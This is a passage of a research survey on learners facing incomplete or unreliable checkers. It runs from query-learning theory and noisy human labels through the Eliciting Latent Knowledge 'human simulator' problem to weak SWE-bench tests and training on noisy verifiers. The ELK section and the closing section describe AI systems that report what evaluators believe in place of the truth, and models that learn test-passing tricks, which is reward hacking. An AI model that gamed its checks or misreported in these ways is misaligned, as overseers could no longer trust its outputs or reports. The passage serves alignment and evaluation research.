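Jha and Seshia also prove that finding a correct program with the fewest possible queries is NP-hard. Their proof starts from the minimum set cover problem, which is to cover a list of elements with as few of the available sets as possible. They create a wrong program for each element and an input for each set, so that an input exposes a wrong program exactly when its set contains the corresponding element. The smallest group of inputs that exposes every wrong program then corresponds to the smallest cover. In practice the tools accept any input that eliminates at least one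 candidate, with no guarantee that it eliminates many others, and do not try to minimize the number of queries.

### Checkers that miss errors

So far, a program has been correct whenever the checker found no error in it. But real checkers often test only some inputs. Solar-Lezama says that Sketch can guarantee a program's correctness only for inputs up to a bound the user sets.

If the checker for the sketch with two blanks tests only the inputs from 0 to 7, it accepts the program ((x OR (x + 3)) + 1) AND x. This program fails on 8, which it leaves unchanged instead of turning into 0, and on eight other inputs up to 31. Of the 1,024 ways to fill the blanks, 32 pass this checker, but only two of those are right for every five-bit number.

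This kind of checker is an incomplete oracle, one that gives no reliable answer on some cases. Jha and Seshia study two types of limit on what it can find. Under both, the learner receives a stream of correct examples, and the checker searches for cases that the candidate wrongly accepts.

Under the first limit, the checker tests only numbers up to a fixed maximum. Suppose that maximum is 1,000 and the intended rule is "accept everything above 6,000". If the learner proposes "accept everything above 5,000", the rule passes, because it is wrong only on the numbers from 5,001 to 6,000, which the checker never tests.

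In the second, the checker checks nothing larger than the largest accepted example the learner has seen. This imitates a common practice in industry, where engineers simulate a new design only for as long as the known correct runs last. Suppose the intended rule is "accept up to 100". Every accepted example is at most 100, so the checker never checks beyond 100. If the learner proposes "accept up to a million", the rule passes even though it is wrong on 999,900 numbers, because they are all outside the checker's range.

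With a checker that finds every error, this second family of rules is easy to learn. The learner proposes "up to 0", then "up to 1", and so on. The checker finds no error until the learner proposes "up to 101", so the learner goes back to "up to 100".

Jha and Seshia conclude that no learner with the limited checker can identify every rule in these families. But their proofs show only that the checker cannot refute the wrong rules. In their model, the stream of examples eventually includes every number the intended rule accepts. A learner that always proposes the strictest rule that fits the examples would therefore settle on "up to 100" once it had seen 100, without help from the checker. It would not know that it had finished, since the next example might be 101. If the examples never included 100, it would stop at a lower limit.

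The type of counterexample matters less than whether the checker can find one. Jha and Seshia prove that a learner can identify no more families of rules when the checker always returns the smallest counterexample than when it returns arbitrary ones. This is because the learner can find the smallest one itself by submitting candidates that each accept a single number.

They also found a case in which a limited checker helps. A learner with too little memory to store its examples can find the size of the largest accepted example by submitting test candidates and seeing when the checker stops rejecting them. It can recover earlier examples that it no longer stores in the same way. A learner with unlimited memory doesn't gain this advantage.

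### Rules that no question can separate

The examples with limits and blanks are cases of a more general fact. Suppose an oracle's answers depend only on how the intended rule labels a set of inputs, S. Outside S, the oracle may give no answer or always answer "pass". Then no questioning strategy can distinguish between two rules that agree on every input in S but differ elsewhere.

1. The learner has no information at the start, so its first question is the same whether the person intends f or g.
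2. The oracle's answer depends only on the labels in S, which are the same for both rules, so the answer is the same.
3. The learner chooses its second question on the basis of the first answer, so that question is also the same, and so is the answer to it.
4. The same reasoning applies to every later question. The learner therefore ends with the same output in both cases, and is wrong about at least one of the two rules.

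The proof holds for any type or number of questions, including membership queries, equivalence queries with counterexamples, and distinguishing inputs. It also holds however intelligent the learner is and however much computing power it has. Making random choices does not help the learner, because the argument above applies to any given sequence of them.

Suppose there are 16 possible inputs and the checker covers 10 of them. Even if the learner finds out the right label for all 10, each of the other six could be a "yes" or a "no", so 2^6 = 64 rules pass every check, and only one of them is the intended rule. A learner that picks among them at random has a 1 in 64 chance of being right. No other method can guarantee better odds whichever of the 64 rules is intended, because its chances of naming each rule cannot add up to more than one. If the person instead has in mind a function with four-bit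 outputs, each unchecked input has 16 possible outputs, so 16^6 functions pass, or nearly 17 million.

Restricting the class of possible rules can reduce these numbers, sometimes to one. Suppose the 16 inputs are the numbers from 0 to 15, the checker covers 0 to 9, and the learner knows that the rule accepts everything up to some limit. If the limit is 5, the checked inputs reveal it exactly, and the learner can infer the six unchecked labels. If the limit is 12, all ten checked inputs get a "yes", and any limit from 9 to 15 is still possible. Even when the limit is 5, the learner can be confident about the unchecked inputs only because it assumes the rule has this form. If the rule accepts everything up to 5 and also 14, the learner will mislabel 14, and the checker will miss the error because it doesn't cover that input.

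### What decides between the remaining rules

When several rules pass every check, something else must determine which one the learner returns. In machine learning, a learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lead it to prefer one rule over others that fit equally well. Seshia's lecture gives an example with three points, (0, 42), (1, 43) and (2, 45), and rules that require some weighted sum of the two coordinates to reach a minimum. Both "y − x is at least 42" and "y − x is at least 0" accept all three points, but only the second accepts (0, 10). A learner could choose between them by, for example, preferring the simpler rule.

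The order in which the learner searches can have the same effect. If the checker looks only as far as the largest accepted example, a learner that starts with a strict limit and relaxes it when an example requires may arrive at "accept up to 100". A learner that starts with "accept up to a million" and tightens its rule only when the checker rejects it will keep that rule. Both learners receive the same examples, and every rule they return passes the same checks.

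With the two blanks and the checker that tests only the inputs from 0 to 7, the result also depends on the order in which the synthesizer tries constants. If it tries 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, it will first find 3 and 1, which give the wrong program. If it starts with −1, 0 and 1, the most common constants in such tricks, it will find −1 and 1, which give the right one. Preferring shorter programs would not help, because the two programs have the same number of steps.

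## Labelers who cannot judge every case: handwritten digits and a hidden diamond

Eric Baum, a computer scientist at the NEC Research Institute, developed an algorithm that learns neural networks from examples and membership queries. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang reported that it could learn quite complicated functions. In 1992, they tried it on handwritten digits, with people answering the queries.

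*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) recounts why this attempt failed. The algorithm typically asked people about images like a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and their answers were too inconsistent for it to use.

Efficient query learners tend to end up asking questions like this. Suppose the learner has one image that everybody calls a 5 and another that everybody calls a 7. In a binary search between them, each answer brings the next question closer to the boundary. The search for the spending limit worked because the manager could tell $75.00 from $75.01, but Angluin and colleagues cite psychology research showing that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends.

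The learner should handle unreliable answers differently depending on their cause. The person may be making random slips, may not know the answer, or may be consistently wrong.

### Asking the same question again

Random slips are the easiest to deal with. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability p, which is less than one half, and that each repetition of a question is independent of the others. The learner asks k times and takes the majority answer. It goes wrong only if at least half the answers are wrong, which means that the share of wrong answers exceeds its average, p, by at least ½ − p. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such deviations, the probability of this is at most

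e^(−2k(½ − p)²)

To keep it below a target δ, the learner needs

k ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(½ − p)²)

With an error rate of 20% and a target of 1%, this is 4.605/0.18, or about 25.6, so 26 repeats are enough. The inequality overestimates the number needed, and an exact calculation gives 13.

A learner that asks many questions needs a lower error rate on each one. If each of the 20 answers in the search for the spending limit has a 1% chance of being wrong, the search may fail almost one time in five. To keep the whole search's chance of failure within 1%, the learner can allow each question a 0.05% chance of error, which takes 43 repeats per question, or 860 answers in total. Angluin and colleagues credit this general technique to Yasubumi Sakakibara.

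The cost rises steeply as the error rate approaches one half.

| Share of wrong answers | Repeats that guarantee a 1% target |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15 |
| 20% | 26 |
| 40% | 231 |
| 49% | 23,026 |

This is a problem for the blurs, because people's answers are closest to random at the boundary, where queries would help the learner most. It is also unclear what would count as a wrong answer there. A large enough survey could establish that 51% of people call a blur a 5, but nobody wrote the blur, so there is no intended digit that would make the majority right.

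The independence of the errors matters even more than the error rate. If the manager misreads a claim because she is tired, asking again tomorrow will probably help. If she has misunderstood the company's policy on alcohol, she will give the same wrong answer 26 times. Asking 26 managers will not help if they all went to the same training session.

### When the person says "I don't know"

Angluin and colleagues introduced limited membership queries to model a person who recognizes the cases they cannot judge. Each answer is either correct or "I don't know", and it stays the same if the learner asks again. An adversary chooses up to ℓ cases that receive "I don't know".

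Suppose the assistant knows that the manager requires some combination of three conditions: the claim has a receipt, is under $100, and is billable to a client. She approves a claim that meets all three. She refuses one that lacks only the receipt and one that fails only the price limit, at $150. She says she doesn't know whether to approve an $80 lunch with a receipt but no client. Two rules fit her answers. One requires all three conditions, and the other requires only the receipt and the price limit. They give different results only for the kind of claim she could not judge.

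Angluin and colleagues count either rule as a success under a criterion they call nonstrict. The final rule must agree with the intended one wherever the person gave, or would have given, an answer, and may give any answer elsewhere. To learn a single list of conditions chosen from n under this criterion, the learner needs at most nℓ + n + 1 limited membership queries and no equivalence queries. In the example, the limit is seven queries, and the assistant used four.

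They justify the criterion by arguing that if a person cannot say whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it does not matter how the rule classifies it. That seems right for blurs, but not for the lunch claim. If small claims with receipts and no client make up 70% of what employees submit, one "successful" rule pays all of them and the other pays none. ℓ counts distinct cases without weighting them by how often they come up or how much depends on them.

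One stricter option is to require the final rule to output "I don't know" in exactly the cases where the person does. The assistant could then send those claims to the finance director, which is probably what a sensible company would want. Michael Frazier and colleagues proposed a model like this in 1994, in which the person is not allowed to say "I don't know" when their other answers already imply the answer.

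The other option is to require the rule to be right everywhere, including on the unanswered cases. The learner then needs equivalence queries, and the person may respond with a counterexample that they could not judge when the learner asked about it directly. With this help, the unanswered cases often add few queries, but not always. Angluin and colleagues construct a class in which the answers on some cases together identify one further case that the learner needs to check. With ten such identifying cases, 20 queries are enough if the person answers everything, but the learner needs at least 11,263 if the person does not answer about those ten. This increase disappears if the learner may propose any rule, even one outside the class.

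### Wrong answers that never change

In a malicious membership query, the person may give a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. An adversary again picks up to ℓ cases where this can happen, and repeating the question doesn't change the answer.

Suppose the manager's intended rule is "has a receipt and is under $100", but whenever the assistant asks about an $80 client lunch without a receipt, she mistakenly approves it. The assistant starts from that lunch with a receipt, which meets all three conditions: it has a receipt, is under $100, and is billable to a client. It removes the receipt, hears "yes", and concludes that receipts don't matter. It finds that the other two conditions do matter and proposes "under $100 and billable to a client". The manager rejects this rule and gives the lunch without a receipt as a counterexample, because her intended rule excludes it. The assistant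 drops its rule, records the correct label, and starts again without asking about that lunch. This time it finds the intended rule.

The method works because the learner depends "on equivalence queries as much as possible, since they are correct", as Angluin and colleagues put it. The table gives their upper limits for an approval rule with three lists of conditions, chosen from 20 possible ones, when the person answers badly on up to five cases.

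| Answers about single cases | Equivalence queries | Membership queries |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 4 | 60 |
| Five "I don't know", final rule free on those cases | 4 | 160 |
| Five "I don't know", final rule right everywhere | 9 | 160 |
| Five wrong | 109 | 21,630 |

They also prove a more general theorem. Suppose a learner can identify a class efficiently from correct answers, and adding a few exceptions to any rule in the class gives another rule in the class that is not much larger. Then the class can also be learned despite persistent errors. Automata have this property. A person who is wrong about five cases gives the same answers as someone correctly applying a rule with those five exceptions, so the usual algorithm works toward the rule with the exceptions. When it proposes that rule, any counterexample must be one of the five cases, since the rule is right about everything else.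 The learner records the correction, discards the other answers and restarts. It restarts only after finding another wrong answer, so it restarts at most five times.

Wrong answers can force a learner to make far more queries than missing answers do. Suppose a learner must find which four of 20 suppliers a manager has banned, and a counterexample may show only that the proposed group is wrong. If the manager says "I don't know" about the banned four and correctly clears the other 16, the learner can identify the banned four by elimination. If she clears all 20, including the banned four, her answers give the learner no information, and it may have to propose almost all of the 4,845 possible groups.

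All the results about wrong answers assume that equivalence queries are answered truthfully. This is a strange assumption if one person answers both types of question, because she has to misjudge the lunch when the assistant asks about it but judge it correctly when she reviews a policy that covers it. The assumption makes more sense if the counterexamples come from another source. For example, the writer of an address knows which digits they meant, so a post office could collect genuine counterexamples from letters that went to the wrong house.

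Without such a source, the manager will judge whole rules by the same mistaken view. She will reject the correct rule and accept the one that contains her error. Her answers will then be identical to those of an honest person who intends a different rule, so the indistinguishability argument from the previous section applies.

### A diamond and a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem in which no person can supply the missing counterexamples. The paper comes from the Alignment Research Center, which works on making powerful AI systems safe.

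An AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. People judge the predicted footage, and the system chooses plans whose footage looks good to them. Many plans are too complicated for anybody to follow. A plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the footage would still look perfect.

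To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the picture in front of the camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on questions that people can answer confidently. They hope that a reporter that learns to answer these correctly will also answer correctly when people cannot check.

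Two different reporters fit this training data. The *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and outputs that.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no | no |
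| A thief takes it behind a convincing picture | no | yes | yes |

If the training data contain only the first two kinds of case, both reporters get the same score. Adding the third kind gives the human simulator a better score than the direct translator. If ten of 1,000 labels come from thefts that nobody noticed, the direct translator disagrees with those ten labels and the human simulator disagrees with none. An equivalence query would fail in the same way, because a person reviewing the direct translator would reject it and offer one of those thefts as the counterexample.

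### Better labels and preferences between reporters

Christiano and colleagues looked for remedies by playing a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other describes a conceivable situation in which the method would fail. Their first proposals were attempts to get correct labels for harder cases.

One approach is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and says that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the label wrong, but one that imitates an extremely thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses, gets it right. That reporter still fails if the AI uses a weakness that depends on physics nobody knows.

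AI assistants could teach people the physics, but Christiano and colleagues see a problem even if the assistants are honest. Training a network to predict something may be much easier than producing an explanation a person can follow, so human understanding could lag behind what the network can predict. They also consider giving people the best predictive model directly, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", in which case people would not know how to use it to answer the question.

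Their other proposals favor reporters with certain internal properties, without changing the labels. The learner in the indistinguishability argument had only the oracle's answers. Here, the developers can also examine how a reporter computes its answers, which gives them another way to choose between two reporters whose answers agree.

| Penalize a reporter for | Why this might favor the direct translator | How a bad reporter could still win |
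|---|---|---|
| Being complex | It translates a few concepts and doesn't need a whole model of a person | If the predictor is large enough, translating it is more complex than modeling a person |
| Using a lot of computation | It can reuse work the predictor has already done | Translation from a huge predictor may be slower than imitating a person |
| Depending on late steps in the prediction | The predictor works out the theft before the final footage | What people will believe may be settled before the theft is |
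| Working with many different predictors | It depends on the details of one predictor, while a simulator needs only the footage | A simulator could check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
| Inconsistent answers across cases | A simulator's answers change suddenly when tampering becomes visible | A reporter could look for answers that pass the consistency checks |

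In an example of the third row, a robber first makes the camera show a permanently safe diamond and only later decides whether to steal it. Once the robber controls the camera, a reporter can be sure that nobody will notice a theft. A reporter that answers "safe" whenever either the diamond or the human belief in its safety is secure therefore finishes sooner than an honest reporter, which has to wait for the robber's decision.

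These objections show that none of the remedies is guaranteed to work. A remedy might still work in practice, because the rules of the game allow objections based on any conceivable situation, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that ordinary training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor already has the information and translating it may be the most natural way to answer. Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case exists at perhaps 50%.

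The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also include the idea of comparing two worlds that look identical on camera, one with the diamond and one without it. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, the answers may differ because of something else, such as a change in the vault's temperature, so the reward would not show that the reporter has identified the world with the diamond. The center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes later research with the more modest aim of distinguishing predictions in which the diamond really stays from those in which it only appears to.

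### Theorems and experiments from 2026

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem. It represents the world as a network of variables that influence each other, only some of which the developers can observe. An AI system answers honestly if it reports the value it considers most probable. The paper calls a system an "evaluation simulator" if it reports the value the evaluator considers most probable.

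Their first result on training is that if an evaluator makes mistakes a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally under that evaluator is an evaluation simulator. This makes precise why the ten unnoticed thefts were harmful, since a predictable mistake changes the best prediction of the label in the cases it affects. If a person instead gives the wrong label at random 20% of the time, the best prediction of the next label is still the correct answer.

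The main theorem of Friedl and colleagues covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It shows that a training method with no preference among systems that perform optimally in training may produce the evaluation simulator. The paper's title overstates this result. The theorem does not show that such a method will produce a dishonest system, and it does not apply to a method that prefers some systems because of how they work inside. The penalties in the table are attempts to create such a preference. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, so they do not address the case where the best model has no "diamond" in it.

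Some researchers have tried to find such a preference inside language models. One method, which needs no labels, looks for a direction in the model's internal activity that gives opposite, confident answers to a statement and its negation, as a direction that tracks truth would. In another method, researchers train on easy questions and hope that the result carries over to hard ones, which was also the original hope for the reporter.

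*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested methods of both kinds on data designed to be difficult for them. In one test, the model saw a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Performance fell because some methods picked up the character's opinion. In another, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, and most methods tracked the statements' political leaning instead. This is to be expected from a method that relies on consistency, because "a conservative would agree with this" also gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, and so does "a person would believe this".

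The methods also had difficulty with two other tests. In one, nearly all the training examples were of the same kind, such as 99% harmless computer commands. The other mixed math with political value judgments that have no correct answer, where a good method should report low confidence. No method was reliable on all the tests, and combining methods helped only partly. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, answering without written reasoning, so the results may not carry over to current models. But a more capable model might represent human beliefs more clearly, which would make it easier for these methods to pick up those beliefs by mistake.

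*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality and telling it each time how good the evaluator is. After training, developers would ask it for the answer an ideal evaluator would give. The model might learn how judgments change as evaluators get better and continue the trend. But no label comes from the ideal evaluator, so a model that reports the truth and one that reports what a slightly better human would think may fit all the training data equally well.

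### Knowing where the labels are biased

It might help if the learner at least knew which cases people misjudge. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper open to critique, Gaikwad (2025) claims that this knowledge is enough when people give feedback by comparing two actions.

In Gaikwad's model, a share α of situations are "hard". There are two possible worlds, + and −, which have different rewards in the hard situations and the same rewards everywhere else. In a hard situation, a person's label favors the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in world + and ½ − ε in world −. In all other situations the labels are coin tosses. Let γ be the average reward a learner loses in world + if it follows the best policy for world −. Gaikwad claims that a learner that can recognize hard situations can reduce its expected loss to η with at most

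(1 / (2αε²)) · ln(γ/η)

queries. It collects labels in hard situations and uses the majority to decide which world it is in.

Gaikwad's example has two actions, and in every hard situation the action that is better in one world is worse in the other. Suppose the actions are booking hotel A and booking hotel B, and that ε is 0.1. The table shows what the learner would observe in a hard situation where A is better in world +.

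| | World + | World − |
|---|---|---|
| Better hotel | A | B |
| Chance that the label favors the better hotel | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that the label favors A | 60% | 60% |

The learner sees only which hotel the label favors, and that has the same distribution in both worlds. The better hotel and the direction of the bias both change between the worlds, and the two changes cancel out. The same is true wherever B is better in world +. Outside the hard situations, the labels are coin tosses in both worlds. The learner therefore cannot tell the worlds apart with any number of queries. The proof of the upper bound counts how often the labels favor the better action, but the learner cannot count this without already knowing which action is better.

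The claimed upper bound is therefore false for this example. Suppose the learner books A with probability q in the situation from the table. It chooses wrongly with probability 1 − q in world + and probability q in world −. These probabilities add up to 1, so its losses in the two worlds, taken across all hard situations, add up to γ, and it loses at least γ/2 in one of them. If 5% of situations are hard and the better hotel is worth one unit more, γ is 0.05 and the learner loses at least 0.025 in one of the worlds. Gaikwad's formula puts the loss at no more than 0.005 after about 2,303 queries.

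Gaikwad also proves a lower bound on the loss after n queries:

(γ/4) · e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε)

This inequality holds in the example, but it greatly overstates what more feedback can achieve. After 2,303 queries, it allows a loss of about one millionth, while the actual minimum is still 0.025.

The majority test would work if the learner knew that labels favored the better hotel 60% of the time in both worlds. But then the labels would only be noisy, and the calculation for repeated questions would apply, with an error rate of 40%. Knowing that some labels are biased is not enough unless the learner also knows the direction of the bias.

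Gaikwad suggests estimating the size of the bias from a separate set of comparisons whose correct answers are known. This would work in the example, because a single trusted answer about a hard situation reveals which world the learner is in. But if there are g groups of hard situations, and the bias in each could independently run either way, there are 2^g possible worlds. The biased labels cannot distinguish them, so by the counting bound the learner needs at least g trusted yes/no answers, however many ordinary labels it has.

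## Code judged by tests

Trusted answers seem easy to get when the task is writing a program, because a computer can run the program and compare its output with the correct output. Programmers collect these comparisons in test suites, which coding agents rely on heavily. An agent writes a change, runs the tests, and revises the change until they all pass.

A test suite is an incomplete oracle. Each test pairs one input with the output the program should produce. If the expected outputs are right, a failed test proves that the program is wrong, but passing every test shows only that it is right on the tested inputs. As the bit-manipulation examples showed, millions of different functions can pass even when just a few inputs are untested.

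### Repairs that passed

Researchers first met this problem on a large scale in automated program repair, where software searches for a code change (a patch) that fixes a bug. Early tools tried many small changes and accepted one that passed the tests. In 2015, two groups checked whether the accepted patches were correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 works on validating patches, describes both studies.

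Qi and colleagues reran patches that earlier tools had reported as successes. Some did not pass their own tests. They had been counted as successes because the software that ran the tests checked only a weak substitute for the program's output. Others passed but damaged features the program was supposed to have. One group of bugs was in the interpreter for the PHP language, and the patched interpreter was also used to check its own test results.

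Smith and colleagues gave the tools one set of tests and judged the patches with a second, independently written set. For the small programs they studied, patches did better on the second set when the first set was stronger. Patches by novice programmers also failed tests the programmers had not seen, so the problem was not limited to automated tools.

Long and Rinard later studied two repair tools and found that wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. The tools found fewer correct patches when they could consider more kinds of change, because they stopped at an early patch that passed.

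Passing the tests is therefore weaker evidence that a program is correct when the task is hard. Suppose half of an agent's attempts at an easy task are correct, and another 5% are wrong but pass. About 91% of the passing attempts are then correct. If only 1% of attempts at a hard task are correct and 5% are again wrong but pass, only one passing attempt in six is correct. An agent that keeps trying the hard task until an attempt passes will almost always finish, but it will return a wrong program five times out of six.

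Benchmarks for language models had the same weakness. According to *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the models' scores fell after EvalPlus added about 80 times more tests to existing collections of short Python problems in 2023.

### One passing patch in five

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, takes its tasks from real software projects. The agent receives the project's code and a bug report or request, then writes a patch. The patch counts as correct if it passes the project's tests, including those the developers added with their own solution. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 such tasks that people have checked.

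The developers wrote those tests to check their own patch. Yu and colleagues point out that this is a different job from telling correct patches from incorrect ones among all those that somebody else might write.

One task in Django, a framework for building websites, concerns code that passes a database password to another program. That program's settings can hold only text, so the developers' patch converts the password to text first. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches by coding agents passed this test without converting the password, but would fail on a password entered as a number.

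To find such gaps, Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests in two stages.

1. A language model wrote extra tests for the task. A separate program traced which lines of code affected the patch or depended on it, and the model wrote further tests for any of these lines that no test had reached.
2. A language model wrote patches that were subtly wrong but passed the original tests. Whenever one of these also passed the extra tests, the model wrote a new test to reject it.

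They then retested 11,041 patches by 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed the stronger ones. The table compares the results with those of UTBoost, an earlier project in which a language model also added tests.

| | Original tests | UTBoost | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with strengthened tests | none | 10 of 500 | 251 of 500 |
| Score of the agent originally in first place | 78.8% | 77.8% | 62.2% |
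| Score of the agent originally in second place | 77.4% | 76.8% | 65.4% |

The leader fell to fifth place, and the second-place agent moved up to first. On average, agents lost 14.6 percentage points. Yu and colleagues also tried to strengthen the tests for 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and succeeded for a similar share of them, so tasks can evidently be much harder without being better tested.

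Even so, about four in five passing patches survived, far more than the repair tools' search results would suggest. The original tests would accept a huge number of wrong patches. Language models avoid many of these through inductive bias, since they have learned from a great deal of human code and mostly propose the kind of change a programmer would make.

### Tests that reject correct programs

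A test can also be too strict, for example by requiring the exact wording of an error message when any clear message would do. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct. The code in 45 of them differed from the developers' own patches, sometimes by changing a different part of the program, so a rule that accepted only the developers' version would have rejected all 45.

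A false "fail" harms a learner as much as the manager's misreading of the $5,242.88 claim, because it rules out the intended program. To reduce false fails, Yu and colleagues had a language model loosen tests that seemed tied to the developers' solution. They also had three models vote on whether each altered patch was wrong, and relaxed any test that rejected a harmless one.

Those votes decide whether a patch that behaves differently from the developers' program is wrong, which running the code cannot show. The Django request, for example, asked for a change in how the program passes on the password and never mentioned numbers, so whether a patch without the conversion is wrong depends on what the project wanted. The 19.8% figure depends on many such judgments, and it may include some acceptable patches. It also leaves out wrong patches that the stronger tests missed.

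OpenAI reviewed 138 SWE-bench tasks that one of its models had often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of more than half. Those tasks were not a random sample, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower. Similarly, Wu and colleagues decline to combine the published error rates into one figure because some studies checked all passing patches, while others looked mainly at suspicious ones.

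### Training on verdicts that are sometimes wrong

Developers also use tests to train models. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, a verifier scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how training is affected when some of the scores are wrong.

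Their problems came from MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises with three tests each. They trained the model on 374 problems, with 16 attempts per problem at each step, and used the correct tests to evaluate it on 90 others. The score is the average share of tests passed, except that an answer without a proper block of code scores −0.25. The main experiments used Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model.

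In the main experiment, the verdicts on each group of 16 attempts were either all reversed or all left alone, at random, with a new draw each time a problem came up. The table shows average scores over three to six training runs at each error rate.

| Chance of reversing the verdicts | Score late in training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | 0.900 |
| 5% | 0.882 | 0.888 |
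| 10% | 0.884 | 0.891 |
| 15% | 0.885 | 0.891 |
| 20% | 0.884 | 0.893 |
| 25% | 0.876 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.806 | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0.355 | 0.599 |
| Untrained model | 0.487 | 0.487 |

The late score fell by only 0.6 percentage points when 20% of the verifier's verdicts were reversed, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Even with that uncertainty, it is surprising that a model can learn well from a verifier that is wrong so often.

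The training method explains much of it. The method compares each attempt with the others in its group, using

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Training makes an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. When all the verdicts are reversed, each reward r becomes 1 − r and the average becomes 1 − m, so A keeps its size and changes its sign. If this happens with probability p, the average push on the model is

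(1 − p) · A + p · (−A) = (1 − 2p) · A

With a 20% error rate, the average update is 60% as strong as with correct verdicts but still in the right direction. Each problem came up about 33 times during the run, so the effect resembles repeatedly asking the same question of a person who makes random errors.

Plesner and colleagues compared four patterns of error, each with 10% of verdicts reversed. Errors did more damage when they affected only some of the attempts in a group.

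| What each random draw reverses | Final score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 |
| All verdicts on a problem | 0.883 |
| One test's verdicts on all 16 attempts | 0.881 |
| All three verdicts on one attempt | 0.863 |
| A single verdict | 0.852 |

Suppose all 16 attempts are correct. Reversing every verdict gives them all the same low reward, so no attempt scores below the others and the model learns nothing from the mistake. If each verdict instead has an independent 10% chance of being reversed, there is an 81% chance that some but not all of the attempts get a low reward, and training then makes those attempts less likely. Some of the patterns were tested in only one or two runs, so the exact differences between patterns are uncertain.

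### What is left at an error rate of 50%

If a verifier wrongly passes half of all incorrect programs and wrongly fails half of all correct ones, its verdicts carry no information. Suppose a program is correct with probability q before the test. After a "pass", the probability is

0.5q / (0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)) = q

and the same calculation gives q after a "fail". Repetition doesn't help, because a correct program and a wrong one produce the same pattern of verdicts. In the formula for training, the factor 1 − 2p is zero.

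The model trained at this error rate ended with an average score of 0.355, below the untrained model's 0.487. But the four runs differed widely, and their best scores during training averaged 0.599, well above the untrained model's score. The model could improve even if the verdicts were worthless, because Plesner and colleagues never reversed the penalty for leaving out the code block. Early in training, the model often ran out of space before finishing an answer, so it could raise its score by learning to finish.

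This may account for a large part of the tolerance in the first table. In a side experiment, two separate random draws determined whether to turn a group's passes into failures and whether to turn its failures into passes. With both probabilities at 50%, the verdicts were again uninformative on average, yet the best score reached 0.781, about 70% of the way from the untrained model's score to the best score with correct verdicts. This result comes from a single setting and from the best moment of training, which inflates it. But if a model can gain this much without usable verdicts on its code, a high score at an error rate of 20% is weaker evidence that it learned to program from noisy verdicts. Plesner and colleagues say they cannot separate the two kinds of improvement using their records.

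### Errors that a learner can find

The experiments also left out persistent errors. A real test suite gives the same wrong result every time it runs on the same code, which changes how a learner can use it.

Suppose a model solves 60% of problems when it works honestly. It also has a trick that never solves the problem but always passes the tests, and it uses the trick in one attempt out of 1,000. An audit at this point would find that the verifier gave the wrong verdict on 0.1% of attempts. Suppose also that each round of training changes how often the model uses each approach in proportion to its average reward. The trick has an average reward of 1 and honest work has an average reward of 0.6, so the odds in favor of the trick grow by a factor of 1/0.6 each round. After 14 rounds the model uses the trick more than half the time. After 23 rounds it uses the trick in more than 99% of attempts,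 so the same verifier is now wrong more than 99% of the time.

The trick has no such advantage when errors are random. If the verifier reverses 5% of verdicts at random, the trick earns 0.05 and honest work earns 0.59, so training eliminates the trick. How safe a verifier is to train against therefore depends on whether its errors follow a pattern that the learner can find, and an error rate measured on one set of programs is weak evidence of that.

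One of Plesner and colleagues' runs looks like a case of this. They replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model ended at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one also passed more incorrect ones. They did only one run with each judge, and nobody established what the model had learned to exploit.

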